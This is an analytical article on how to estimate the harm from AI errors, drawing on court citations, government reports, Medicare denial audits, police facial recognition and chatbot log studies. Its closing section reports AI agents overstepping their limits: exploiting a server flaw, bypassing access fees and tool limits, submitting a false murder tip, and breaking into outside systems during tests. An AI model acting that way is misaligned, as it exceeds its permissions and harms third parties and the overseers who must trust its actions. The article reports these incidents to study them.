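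The people in the database may not be typical of those who make the mistake. Most represented themselves, but more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In an analysis of 114 cases involving American lawyers, published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, the great majority involved solo practitioners or small firms. These lawyers may rely on AI more, but large firms may also have staff who remove false citations before anyone outside the firm sees them.

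### What a random sample of filings would add

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the citations in a random sample of court filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes the closest study, in which researchers collected complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from courts in four American states. They estimated that AI had helped draft more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. The study measured the use of AI rather than its errors, and even use was hard to measure, because one detector labelled anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings.

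Citations would be easier to check than style. Free Law Project, the charity Hicks writes for, runs a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. Suppose lawyers and litigants file ten million documents a year, 50,000 of them (0.5%) contain an invented ruling, and 1,000 of those end up in a database like Charlotin's. Dividing 1,000 by ten million gives 0.01%, which is 50 times too low. Researchers who checked 10,000 filings drawn at random would expect to find about 50 with an invented ruling, and could say that the true share is probably between 0.36% and 0.64%.

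If judges became twice as good at spotting invented rulings, the database would grow twice as fast but the number found in the sample wouldn't change, whereas if lawyers became more careful, both would fall. Researchers who had both could tell whether judges were catching more errors or lawyers were making fewer, and could estimate what share of invented rulings the courts miss. The sample would need to include state trial courts, where most cases are and where records are hardest to get, and a person would have to check every citation that the software couldn't find.

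### When the judge believes it

A court that spots an invented ruling doesn't base its decision on it, so most of the 2,334 cases are near misses for the judge. But the people who filed the documents had already acted on the AI's output, and some paid fines or lost their clients' trust. The same case can therefore count as a caught error or as a decision based on an error, depending on whose decision a researcher is studying.

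Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who submitted fabricated citations still won because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

Known cases in which a judge relied on the fabrication are much rarer. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge's order refusing to reopen a divorce case had cited two rulings that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The wife pointed out the false rulings on appeal, and the state's Court of Appeals set the order aside. That year two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, also withdrew decisions that contained false material. They later told the Senate that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools.

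The Georgia order clearly lacked part of its stated ground, so it meets one half of the definition of a decision based on an AI error. It is uncertain whether the judge would have decided differently without the two rulings, just as it was uncertain for the police officers in Birmingham. All three decisions came to light because a party to the case read them closely and objected. A losing party who can't afford a lawyer is less likely to do that, and if no one objects, a database built from later rulings would not contain the case.

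### Reports for governments

Usually no opposing side or outside reviewer checks a consultant's report. In 2025 Deloitte gave the Australian government a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid part of its fee. GPTZero later checked the report's 141 citations and classified 19 as AI inventions. Later that year journalists at *The Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for the province.

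These reports are closer to consequential decisions than most scientific papers, because governments commission them to act on them. But outsiders found the errors in documents that happened to interest them. Nobody has checked a random sample of consultants' reports, so we can't tell from these cases whether invented references appear in one report in ten or one in a thousand.

### Does a false reference change anything?

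Authors whose references turn out to be false usually say that their findings still stand. Deloitte said this about its Australian report and did not change its recommendations. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations with a flawed foundation. Both could be right, because a recommendation can be sound even if the report gives no good reason to believe it.

The same argument has arisen in science. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fraudulent papers, found that a paper in a dental journal cited a garbled version of his work. Brett Duane, one of the paper's authors, told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference, that someone had added it by accident during drafting, and that it did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference to cite Cabanac's real paper. Cabanac was not reassured and compared a paper with invented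 references to a plane with nonexistent bolts.

How much a reference matters depends on what it supports. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, argue that an invented study in a review article can amount to invented data, because the reviewed studies are the evidence. An invented study in an introduction may only illustrate a point that everyone accepts. Topaz similarly favours correction over retraction if one or two incidental references are false, as in 91% of the papers his team identified. Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, would retract all of those papers.

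The editors' position is stronger than it first appears, because an author who cites a study that doesn't exist cannot have read it and may not have read the others either. Chris Graf, who oversees research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, said that false references more often reflect broader problems with a paper than an isolated slip. False references may therefore be more useful as a sign of careless work than as a measure of damage.

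An invented study would have to pass through several steps to harm patients, because doctors follow treatment guidelines, which rest on reviews, which rest on individual studies. Topaz fears that such a study could affect every later step. The audit gives some grounds for concern, since review articles were 57% more likely than other papers to contain a fabricated reference, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. In one paper on bladder surgery, 18 of 30 references were false. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that such material has already reached systematic reviews that inform care. But the researchers did not measure how many patients received a different treatment as a result.

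The tracer also misses most kinds of error. Hicks lists three that can occur even when every citation looks real: a genuine ruling that doesn't support the point, a ruling that a higher court has overturned, and an argument that concedes something the client should have kept. Medical papers had similar problems long before chatbots, and reviews have found errors in about a quarter of journal references. Hosseini calls invented references "low-hanging fruit" and thinks inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the bigger problem. Other errors, such as leaving a patient's allergy out of a summary, involve no reference to check.

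Researchers also can't estimate the other errors by multiplying the number of invented references by a fixed factor. In one experiment that Naddaf and Quill cite, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% were invented, and 45% of the rest contained mistakes, so there were almost two flawed references to real work for every invented one. A newer model that looks up each source before citing it might invent none and still misreport what the sources say. Publishers and courts are also starting to screen references automatically. If the screening works, invented references will disappear from finished documents, even if writers check everything else as little as before.

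## What is found when decisions are re-examined?

Checking references can show that a writer trusted an AI system's output, but seldom whether anyone made a worse decision because of it. Researchers can get closer to answering that by asking independent reviewers to judge an organisation's past decisions again from the files, then tracing the wrong ones to their cause. If the reviewers examine every decision or a random sample, researchers can estimate how often the organisation's decisions are wrong. If the files also contain the AI system's output, reviewers can work out how many of the wrong decisions rested on an AI error, even if nobody noticed the error at the time.

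Few organisations keep such files, and fewer invite outsiders to review them. The published re-examinations mostly establish how many decisions were wrong and only partly explain why.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. MiDAS checked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, sent the claimant a questionnaire, and could treat a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. It followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, so its error rate doesn't indicate how often today's AI systems err. However, the state later rechecked tens of thousands of the system's findings, which hardly any other authority has done.

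The agency that pays the benefits began with 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. It reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). By August 2017 it had reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from the period that nobody had appealed. The breakdown comes from SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by a small-business association:

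| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% reversal rate in the first batch was higher than the rate for the computer's findings as a whole. If that batch was part of the 40,195, the agency reversed only about three quarters of the rest. The first batch was very large, at 22,427 cases, but it gave the wrong overall rate because nobody had picked the cases at random.

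The cases that went to investigators may have differed from the others, for instance by having stronger evidence, so the table does not show that an investigator halves the error rate. The 44% is also not a baseline for decisions made without a computer, since MiDAS had started those cases too.

A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to all the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an update on the cases that had involved staff, attributed only 5% of reversals to the absence of any overpayment. Someone who was overpaid because of an honest mistake can still owe the money, even though the fraud finding was wrong. The agency owed a refund in 13% of the reversed cases, because it had often collected nothing. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment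 fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that 2,571 people in the first batch were due refunds, or about one for every eight reversals. Wrong decisions were therefore far more common than financial losses the state could repay, though an accusation of fraud can also do harm that a refund doesn't cover. The state refunded $20.8 million in total, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

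The agency was checking its own work, so the review was not independent, although the agency was under heavy public pressure to admit mistakes. The review also covered only people the system had accused, so it shows what share of the accusations were wrong but not how often MiDAS missed real fraud.

### What 247 files can show

Reviewers don't need to read every case. A good model is *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General. Medicare is the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is called prior authorisation.

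The inspectors asked 15 of the largest insurers for every request the insurers had refused in the first week of June 2019. They drew 250 at random, of which 247 were eligible. Specialists in Medicare's rules read each file, and a doctor also read it if the refusal depended on medical need. If that doctor thought the patient needed the treatment, a panel of three had to agree before the inspectors counted the refusal as a mistake.

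An estimated 13.3% of the refusals (8.9% to 19.3%, allowing for sampling error) met Medicare's coverage rules, so the traditional public programme would probably have paid. Scaled up, that is about 1,600 refusals in one week. The insurers reversed only about a fifth of these within three months.

The procedure tends to produce a low figure, because a doctor who judged a treatment necessary had to persuade a panel, while a judgment that it was unnecessary was usually final. But the inspectors couldn't always say whether a refusal broke the rules. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Medicare's own rules contain no such condition, but they let insurers add criteria that are "no more restrictive", and officials had never explained exactly what that meant. Better medical evidence wouldn't settle such a case, because the disagreement is about the standard.

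In a parallel sample of refused payments, the inspectors asked about a physiotherapy bill, and the insurer discovered that its software had picked the wrong tax number for the provider. The same fault may have affected 163 other bills. The inspectors grouped causes under headings such as insurers' own criteria, needless requests for documents, staff mistakes and system errors. None of these headings isolates an algorithm's advice, so the 13.3% is a rate of wrong decisions, not of decisions based on AI errors.

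### Appeals as a partial audit

An appeal is also a re-examination, but the people affected choose which decisions to appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals, at least partly.

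It would be easy to conclude that about 80% of all refusals were wrong. For every 1,000 refusals, though, there were 115 appeals, of which 93 succeeded and 22 failed. The other 885 refusals went unchallenged, and everything depends on what one assumes about them:

| Assumption about the 885 unchallenged refusals | Wrong refusals per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None were wrong | 93 |
| 4.5% were wrong | 133 |
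| 80.7% were wrong, as among the appeals | 807 |
| All were wrong | 978 |

The appeals therefore show only that between 9.3% and 97.8% of refusals were wrong, or between about 380,000 and four million. The second row matches the inspectors' 13.3%, although that figure is from 2019 and covers fewer insurers. The inspectors' 247 files gave a range about ten percentage points wide, compared with more than 88 points from some 470,000 appeals.

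Even these bounds assume that every appeal reached the right result. KFF points out that an appeal may succeed because the doctor now sends a missing document, in which case the first refusal was reasonable on the evidence available. Insurers also have motives to give way even when a refusal was correct. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that in Medicare Advantage, a refusal the insurer upholds goes automatically to an outside reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's public quality rating. If few people appeal, paying the claims of those who do may also be cheaper than defending the refusals.

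The same analysis gives figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last two columns below apply the same calculation to each:

| Type of care | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share of wrong refusals | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |

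Appeals against refusals of nursing care succeeded more than twice as often as appeals against the other refusals. But people appealed against a smaller share of the nursing care refusals, so successful appeals make up a similar share of all refusals in each row. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether people refused nursing care appealed only when they were sure to win, or whether those refusals were really worse.

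Nursing care is also where algorithms have caused the most argument. naviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, handled half of the requests in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers June 2024. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026), from the care providers' association LeadingAge, says that naviHealth uses an algorithm in deciding on admissions and lengths of stay. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's refusals that were appealed.

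Patients' families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 alleged, based on the share of appeals that succeeded, that the algorithm had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions. The 2024 figures for nursing care are consistent with an error rate of 90%, but also with one as low as 20%. They also don't show that the high success rate of appeals is specific to the algorithm. If people appealed equally often against all insurers and contractors, about 92% of appeals against refusals that naviHealth had not issued succeeded, only slightly below the rate for those it had issued.

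Michigan's unemployment fraud cases are unusual because appealed findings can be compared with those nobody appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), on a trade website, reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding confirmed. A later review reversed 70% of the unchallenged findings, so applying the appeals rate of 92% to them would have overstated the error rate by 22 percentage points. The gap may have been no larger partly because many people could not appeal in time, as the auditor also found that the agency had failed to give proper notice. The gap was much wider in Medicare Advantage, where insurers overturned about 75% of appealed refusals in 2014 to 2016, and the inspectors found only 13.3% of a random sample of refusals to be wrong in 2019. Because the gap varies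 this much, no standard correction can turn an appeals rate into an error rate.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. Under the new rules, insurers can publish percentages without the number of appeals, so readers cannot calculate even the wide bounds above for 2025.

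### Medicare's AI pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR, in which six technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments in six states. In Texas, software flags doubtful requests and a clinician then reviews them, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR's Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*. Across the pilot, a clinician must review every refusal.

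The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) includes early figures for Texas that the *Washington Post* reported. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and the total rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians thus approved roughly 58% of the requests that had not passed the first step. If the software had recommended refusing those requests, that would be an alarming error rate, and the physicians' approvals would count as near misses. But the software may only have passed uncertain cases to a person, as its designers intended, which would make the approvals a routine part of the process. Researchers would need the software's recommendation on each request to tell which happened.

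A final refusal rate of 16% is also hard to judge. It is about twice the 2024 rate in Medicare Advantage, but lower than the 22.9% in traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes that year. The three rates cover different treatments, and the 16% comes from the first months in one state, Texas.

In other states, the companies differed widely in how they handled requests. Records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) quotes a letter in which Medicare told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. In Ohio, a company planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready, so a low refusal rate there wouldn't be evidence of accurate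 AI. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

Appeals will be even less informative here than in Medicare Advantage. A doctor can resubmit a refused request, but can formally appeal only after treating the patient without authorisation and being refused payment by Medicare (National Law Review). Patients who give up never appear in the appeals figures. The companies earn a share of the money that refusals save and lose it when an appeal succeeds, so their income also depends on how often refusals are appealed. In June 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter that Medicare had released no comprehensive data (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Independent doctors could learn much by reviewing a random sample of the 20,000 refusals, but nobody appears to have published such a review.

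### Arrests with no list of searches

American police forces often search for a suspect by running a photograph through facial recognition software, which returns similar faces from a database. Michigan and Medicare had lists of their decisions, but there is no national list of these searches or of the arrests that follow. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had identified at least eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after such a match, and journalists have reported more since then.

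Dividing the eight arrests by the number of searches gives an almost meaningless rate. The supplier Clearview AI told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used its software for nearly a million searches, which would make the rate about one in 125,000. But police also use other suppliers, most searches lead to no arrest, and the eight include only cases that reached a journalist. People rarely find out that software picked them. The *Post* found that police in Miami had told only about one in 16 of the people they arrested after a search that the software had been used.

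The known cases show how the errors got through. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had wrongly matched a blurry security image to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had only watched the video and had not seen the theft, so the check that should have caught the error relied on the same poor image. Without the match, police would have had no reason to put his picture in the set, so this is one of the clearer examples of a decision based on an AI error.

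When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, the police agreed to review every case since 2017 in which they had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Such a review can yield an error rate because it covers all of these warrants, not just cases that drew complaints. It would still miss arrests made without a warrant and cases where an officer left the facial recognition search out of the file.

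### A strike with a disputed cause

For other decisions, the cause is unclear even though the result is known. In February 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November that press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

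### What hospitals learned from reading files

Medicine has the best evidence of how much re-examination adds to reports. Hospitals long relied on staff to report when treatment had harmed a patient. With the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers, usually nurses, instead read a sample of patient files and look for "triggers", signs that something may have gone wrong, such as a dose of an antidote or an unplanned return to the operating theatre. When they find one, they read further to see whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor confirms the result.

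Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, compared three methods on the same 795 patient files from three American hospitals:

| Method | Adverse events found |
|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 |
| Automated search of hospitals' administrative data | 35 |
| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 |

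The file reviewers found almost 90 events for each one that staff had reported, even though all three hospitals had well-established safety programmes. A manager who saw only the four staff reports would have thought that harm was extremely rare, but it occurred in about a third of admissions.

The ratio doesn't transfer directly to AI. The tool counts harm from medical care, including unpreventable harm, and it works because harm to a hospital patient tends to leave traces in the file. When a council wrongly refuses someone housing, the consequences appear outside the council's files. A similar tool for AI-assisted decisions would need its own triggers, such as a decision that staff later reversed, a second application from the same person, or an employee's change to the system's recommendation. It would miss wrong decisions that set off none of these triggers, so reviewers would also have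 to read some files without them.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when wrong decisions are rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as in surveys about rare events. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of those but also wrongly flag 5% of the correct ones will report 67 mistakes, of which 49 are false alarms. The usual remedy is to have a second person judge the file without seeing the first verdict and a panel settle any disagreements, as the Medicare inspectors did.

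Even experts can disagree severely. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 doctors review 111 hospital deaths, most of them several times. When one doctor thought better care would probably or definitely have prevented a death, another reviewer was about as likely to call it definitely not preventable (18%) as to agree (16%).

The estimate also depended on the question reviewers were asked. The doctors rated 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable. When Hayward and Hofer allowed for variation between reviewers and asked who would have lived at least three more months in good mental health, the estimate fell to 0.5%, partly because many of the patients were dying anyway. Similarly, a reviewer who asks whether the AI was wrong will count far more cases than one who asks whether the outcome would have been better without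 the AI, and both may report their count as the number of people harmed by AI errors.

Reviewers also tend to judge a decision more harshly if they know it ended badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney tested this in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases that were identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one version and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent.

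Investigators usually review AI errors after something has gone wrong, and knowing the outcome can bias their judgement of the decision. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened, makes this worse. A doctor who knows that a tumour was there will see it on the scan and wonder how anyone could have trusted the software. To reduce both biases, researchers can remove the outcome from the file and mix in decisions that turned out well. It is just as important to withhold the AI system's output until the reviewer has formed a view. Trials with clinicians have shown that wrong advice can sway experts, so a reviewer who reads it too early may approve a bad decision for the same reason that the original doctor made it.

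## How often is AI wrong in ordinary use, and what do users do next?

Companies that run AI systems can record every question and answer, so they could start with the AI output instead of working back from the result, as reviewers of old decisions do. These records would also provide the total number of answers, which is needed to calculate an error rate and is missing from most other methods. But the most commonly quoted error rates come from tests.

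### What a 59% "hallucination rate" means

Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, tests factual recall with *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions in six fields. In November 2026 the firm gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, a "hallucination rate" of 59%. A month earlier it had given Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4%. Astra's rate does not necessarily mean that more than half of its answers are false.

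But the denominator is only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those on which it guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. To get the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, one multiplies the rate by the share not answered correctly. Three invented models show the difference:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | No answer |
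|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 59% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| B | 60% | 59% | 23.6% | 16.4% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 8% | 72% |

Model A has almost six times the hallucination rate of model C but gives fewer wrong answers. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis, at 1%. Small models know few obscure facts, so it presumably achieved this rate by declining to answer most of the time.

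Even the fourth column would not show how often users receive wrong answers. The test's questions are deliberately difficult, whereas many people ask an assistant to shorten an email or fix some code, and many assistants can search the web before they reply. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed the test to discourage guessing, because a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question. The test is a reasonable way to compare how models respond to questions they can't answer correctly, but it can't show how often such questions come up in ordinary use.

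### Prompts that resemble real ones

OpenAI has come closer to measuring an error rate for ordinary use. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) is the system card for GPT-5.2, a report on how the model was tested, which developers usually publish when they release a model. According to a summary by the website Aigazine, OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the answers.

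| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns differ so much because each response makes many claims. If errors were spread evenly and all of them were major, an error rate of 0.8% per claim would put a major error in 5.8% of responses that made about seven claims each. The second column is more useful for studying decisions, because people usually act on an answer as a whole. All three rows describe "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, so the figures don't apply to the faster version OpenAI offers alongside them.

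The AI grader is another source of uncertainty. In its original GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that people who checked the grader's verdicts agreed with it on 75% of claims, and that the grader was often right when they disagreed. False alarms were rare, because the grader flagged fewer than 1% of all claims, but that low rate doesn't show how many errors it missed. If it caught only half of them, the true error rate for GPT-5.2 would be about 1.6% of claims.

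People who graded AI answers themselves have reported much higher error rates, though for harder questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists from 22 public broadcasters to judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. The widely reported figure of 45% also includes answers whose only significant fault was something else, such as a missing or misleading source.

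In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center tested eight AI search tools by giving them excerpts from news articles and asking for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. The researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results, so the tools can be compared with ordinary search, which did better.

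Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. The researchers also wrote the questions, so neither study shows how often AI is wrong on the questions users ask. Few people use a chatbot to trace a paragraph to its publisher, and news is an unusually hard subject because the right answer can change overnight. Neither Google nor Anthropic seems to have published a comparable error rate for everyday conversations.

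### The errors that users noticed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the model on real ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made errors less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. OpenAI warns that it chose these conversations because they are prone to errors, so the error rates should be much higher than in normal use.

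Users can flag only the errors they notice, so a model could improve greatly on this test while making as many inconspicuous mistakes as before. The test may also make new models look better than they are. It consists of answers that an older model got wrong, so a new model could avoid many of those mistakes without being more accurate in general, just as a student might correctly answer a question that an equally able classmate missed.

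### People who came back to say they regretted it

Conversations occasionally show what a person did with an answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The lead authors work at Anthropic. They were studying "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation leaving someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values.

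A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had occurred. The researchers worked from summaries and did not read users' conversations without permission.

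| What Claude looked for | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that someone had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

For the last row, the main sign was regret. People sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to write things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". For distorted beliefs, the signs included people acting on those beliefs, such as by ending a relationship or filing documents. Most of these people still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, so a search for regret alone would have missed them.

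The second row also includes conversations with moderate distortion potential, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% wouldn't show how often severe potential leads to actual distortion.

Sharma and colleagues think the last two figures are probably minimums, since many people never return to the conversation or never realise that anything went wrong. The argument is good but assumes that the classifier raises few false alarms. The study describes 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's actions. If Claude checked all of these for regret and wrongly saw it in 2%, it would have reported about 263 false cases, nearly as many as the total it found.

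The published check on the classifier is too lenient to rule this out. More than 95% of the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's rating. But on a four-level scale, a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human chose "severe".

The cases also differ from decisions based on AI errors. A well-written message to an ex-partner can contain nothing false and still cause regret. In conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, Claude mostly endorsed what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. Someone who missed a deadline because Claude gave the wrong date would probably not appear among these cases, because the researchers rated minor factual errors as mild at most and didn't check mild cases for consequences.

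The researchers imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found, 48,000 of those would show signs of distorted beliefs and 18,000 would show signs of actions that didn't fit the person's values.

The averages also depend on what people talk about. Claude rated about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total, so if programmers moved to another product, the overall rate would rise even though Claude had not changed.

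User ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. People evidently like some answers that may mislead them, which is another reason to doubt that flagged errors are typical of all errors.

### Where the log stops

Most chatbot conversations end before the user makes a decision. Suppose someone asks how long they have to appeal a parking fine, and the chatbot says 28 days when the rule is 14. They thank it and close the window, so the developer's log looks the same as if the answer had been right. The council records the late appeal and the larger fine, under a name the developer may not know.

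When West Midlands Police relied on a football match that Copilot had invented, a log kept by Microsoft could similarly have shown the search and its result, but not the email to the commander, the report or the ban on the fans. An investigator with only the log would not have known that anyone relied on the result.

Logs contain hints about what users do next. When people let Claude make decisions for them, Sharma and colleagues found that they often accepted its text with replies such as "perfect" or "I'll send this", and seldom objected. But the researchers selected these conversations for their high level of delegation, so the sample can't represent users in general. A user who writes "I'll send this" may also never send it. Someone who copies an answer may be about to check it, and someone who stops replying may have followed the advice or given up on it. Experiments avoid this problem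 by recording both the advice and the choice.

### When the log contains the action

An AI agent takes actions itself, so its log can include the action as well as the error. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company found in its records. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

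On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia site that collects information about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a false tip there. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields empty. The site's records showed that the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police.

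This was a near miss for the police, but Anthropic's log could show only that Claude had submitted the form. Someone had to check the website's records to learn what happened next.

A complete log also doesn't help until somebody reads the relevant part. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months. If the tip had been plausible and the spam filter had let it through, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a man nobody had seen.

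The logs are difficult to search because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of these. Claude reviewed them and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

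Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be about one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably don't belong in the denominator, because an agent without internet access cannot break into an outside system. Finding the four known incidents again is also weak evidence that the search was thorough, because a method that detects only half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

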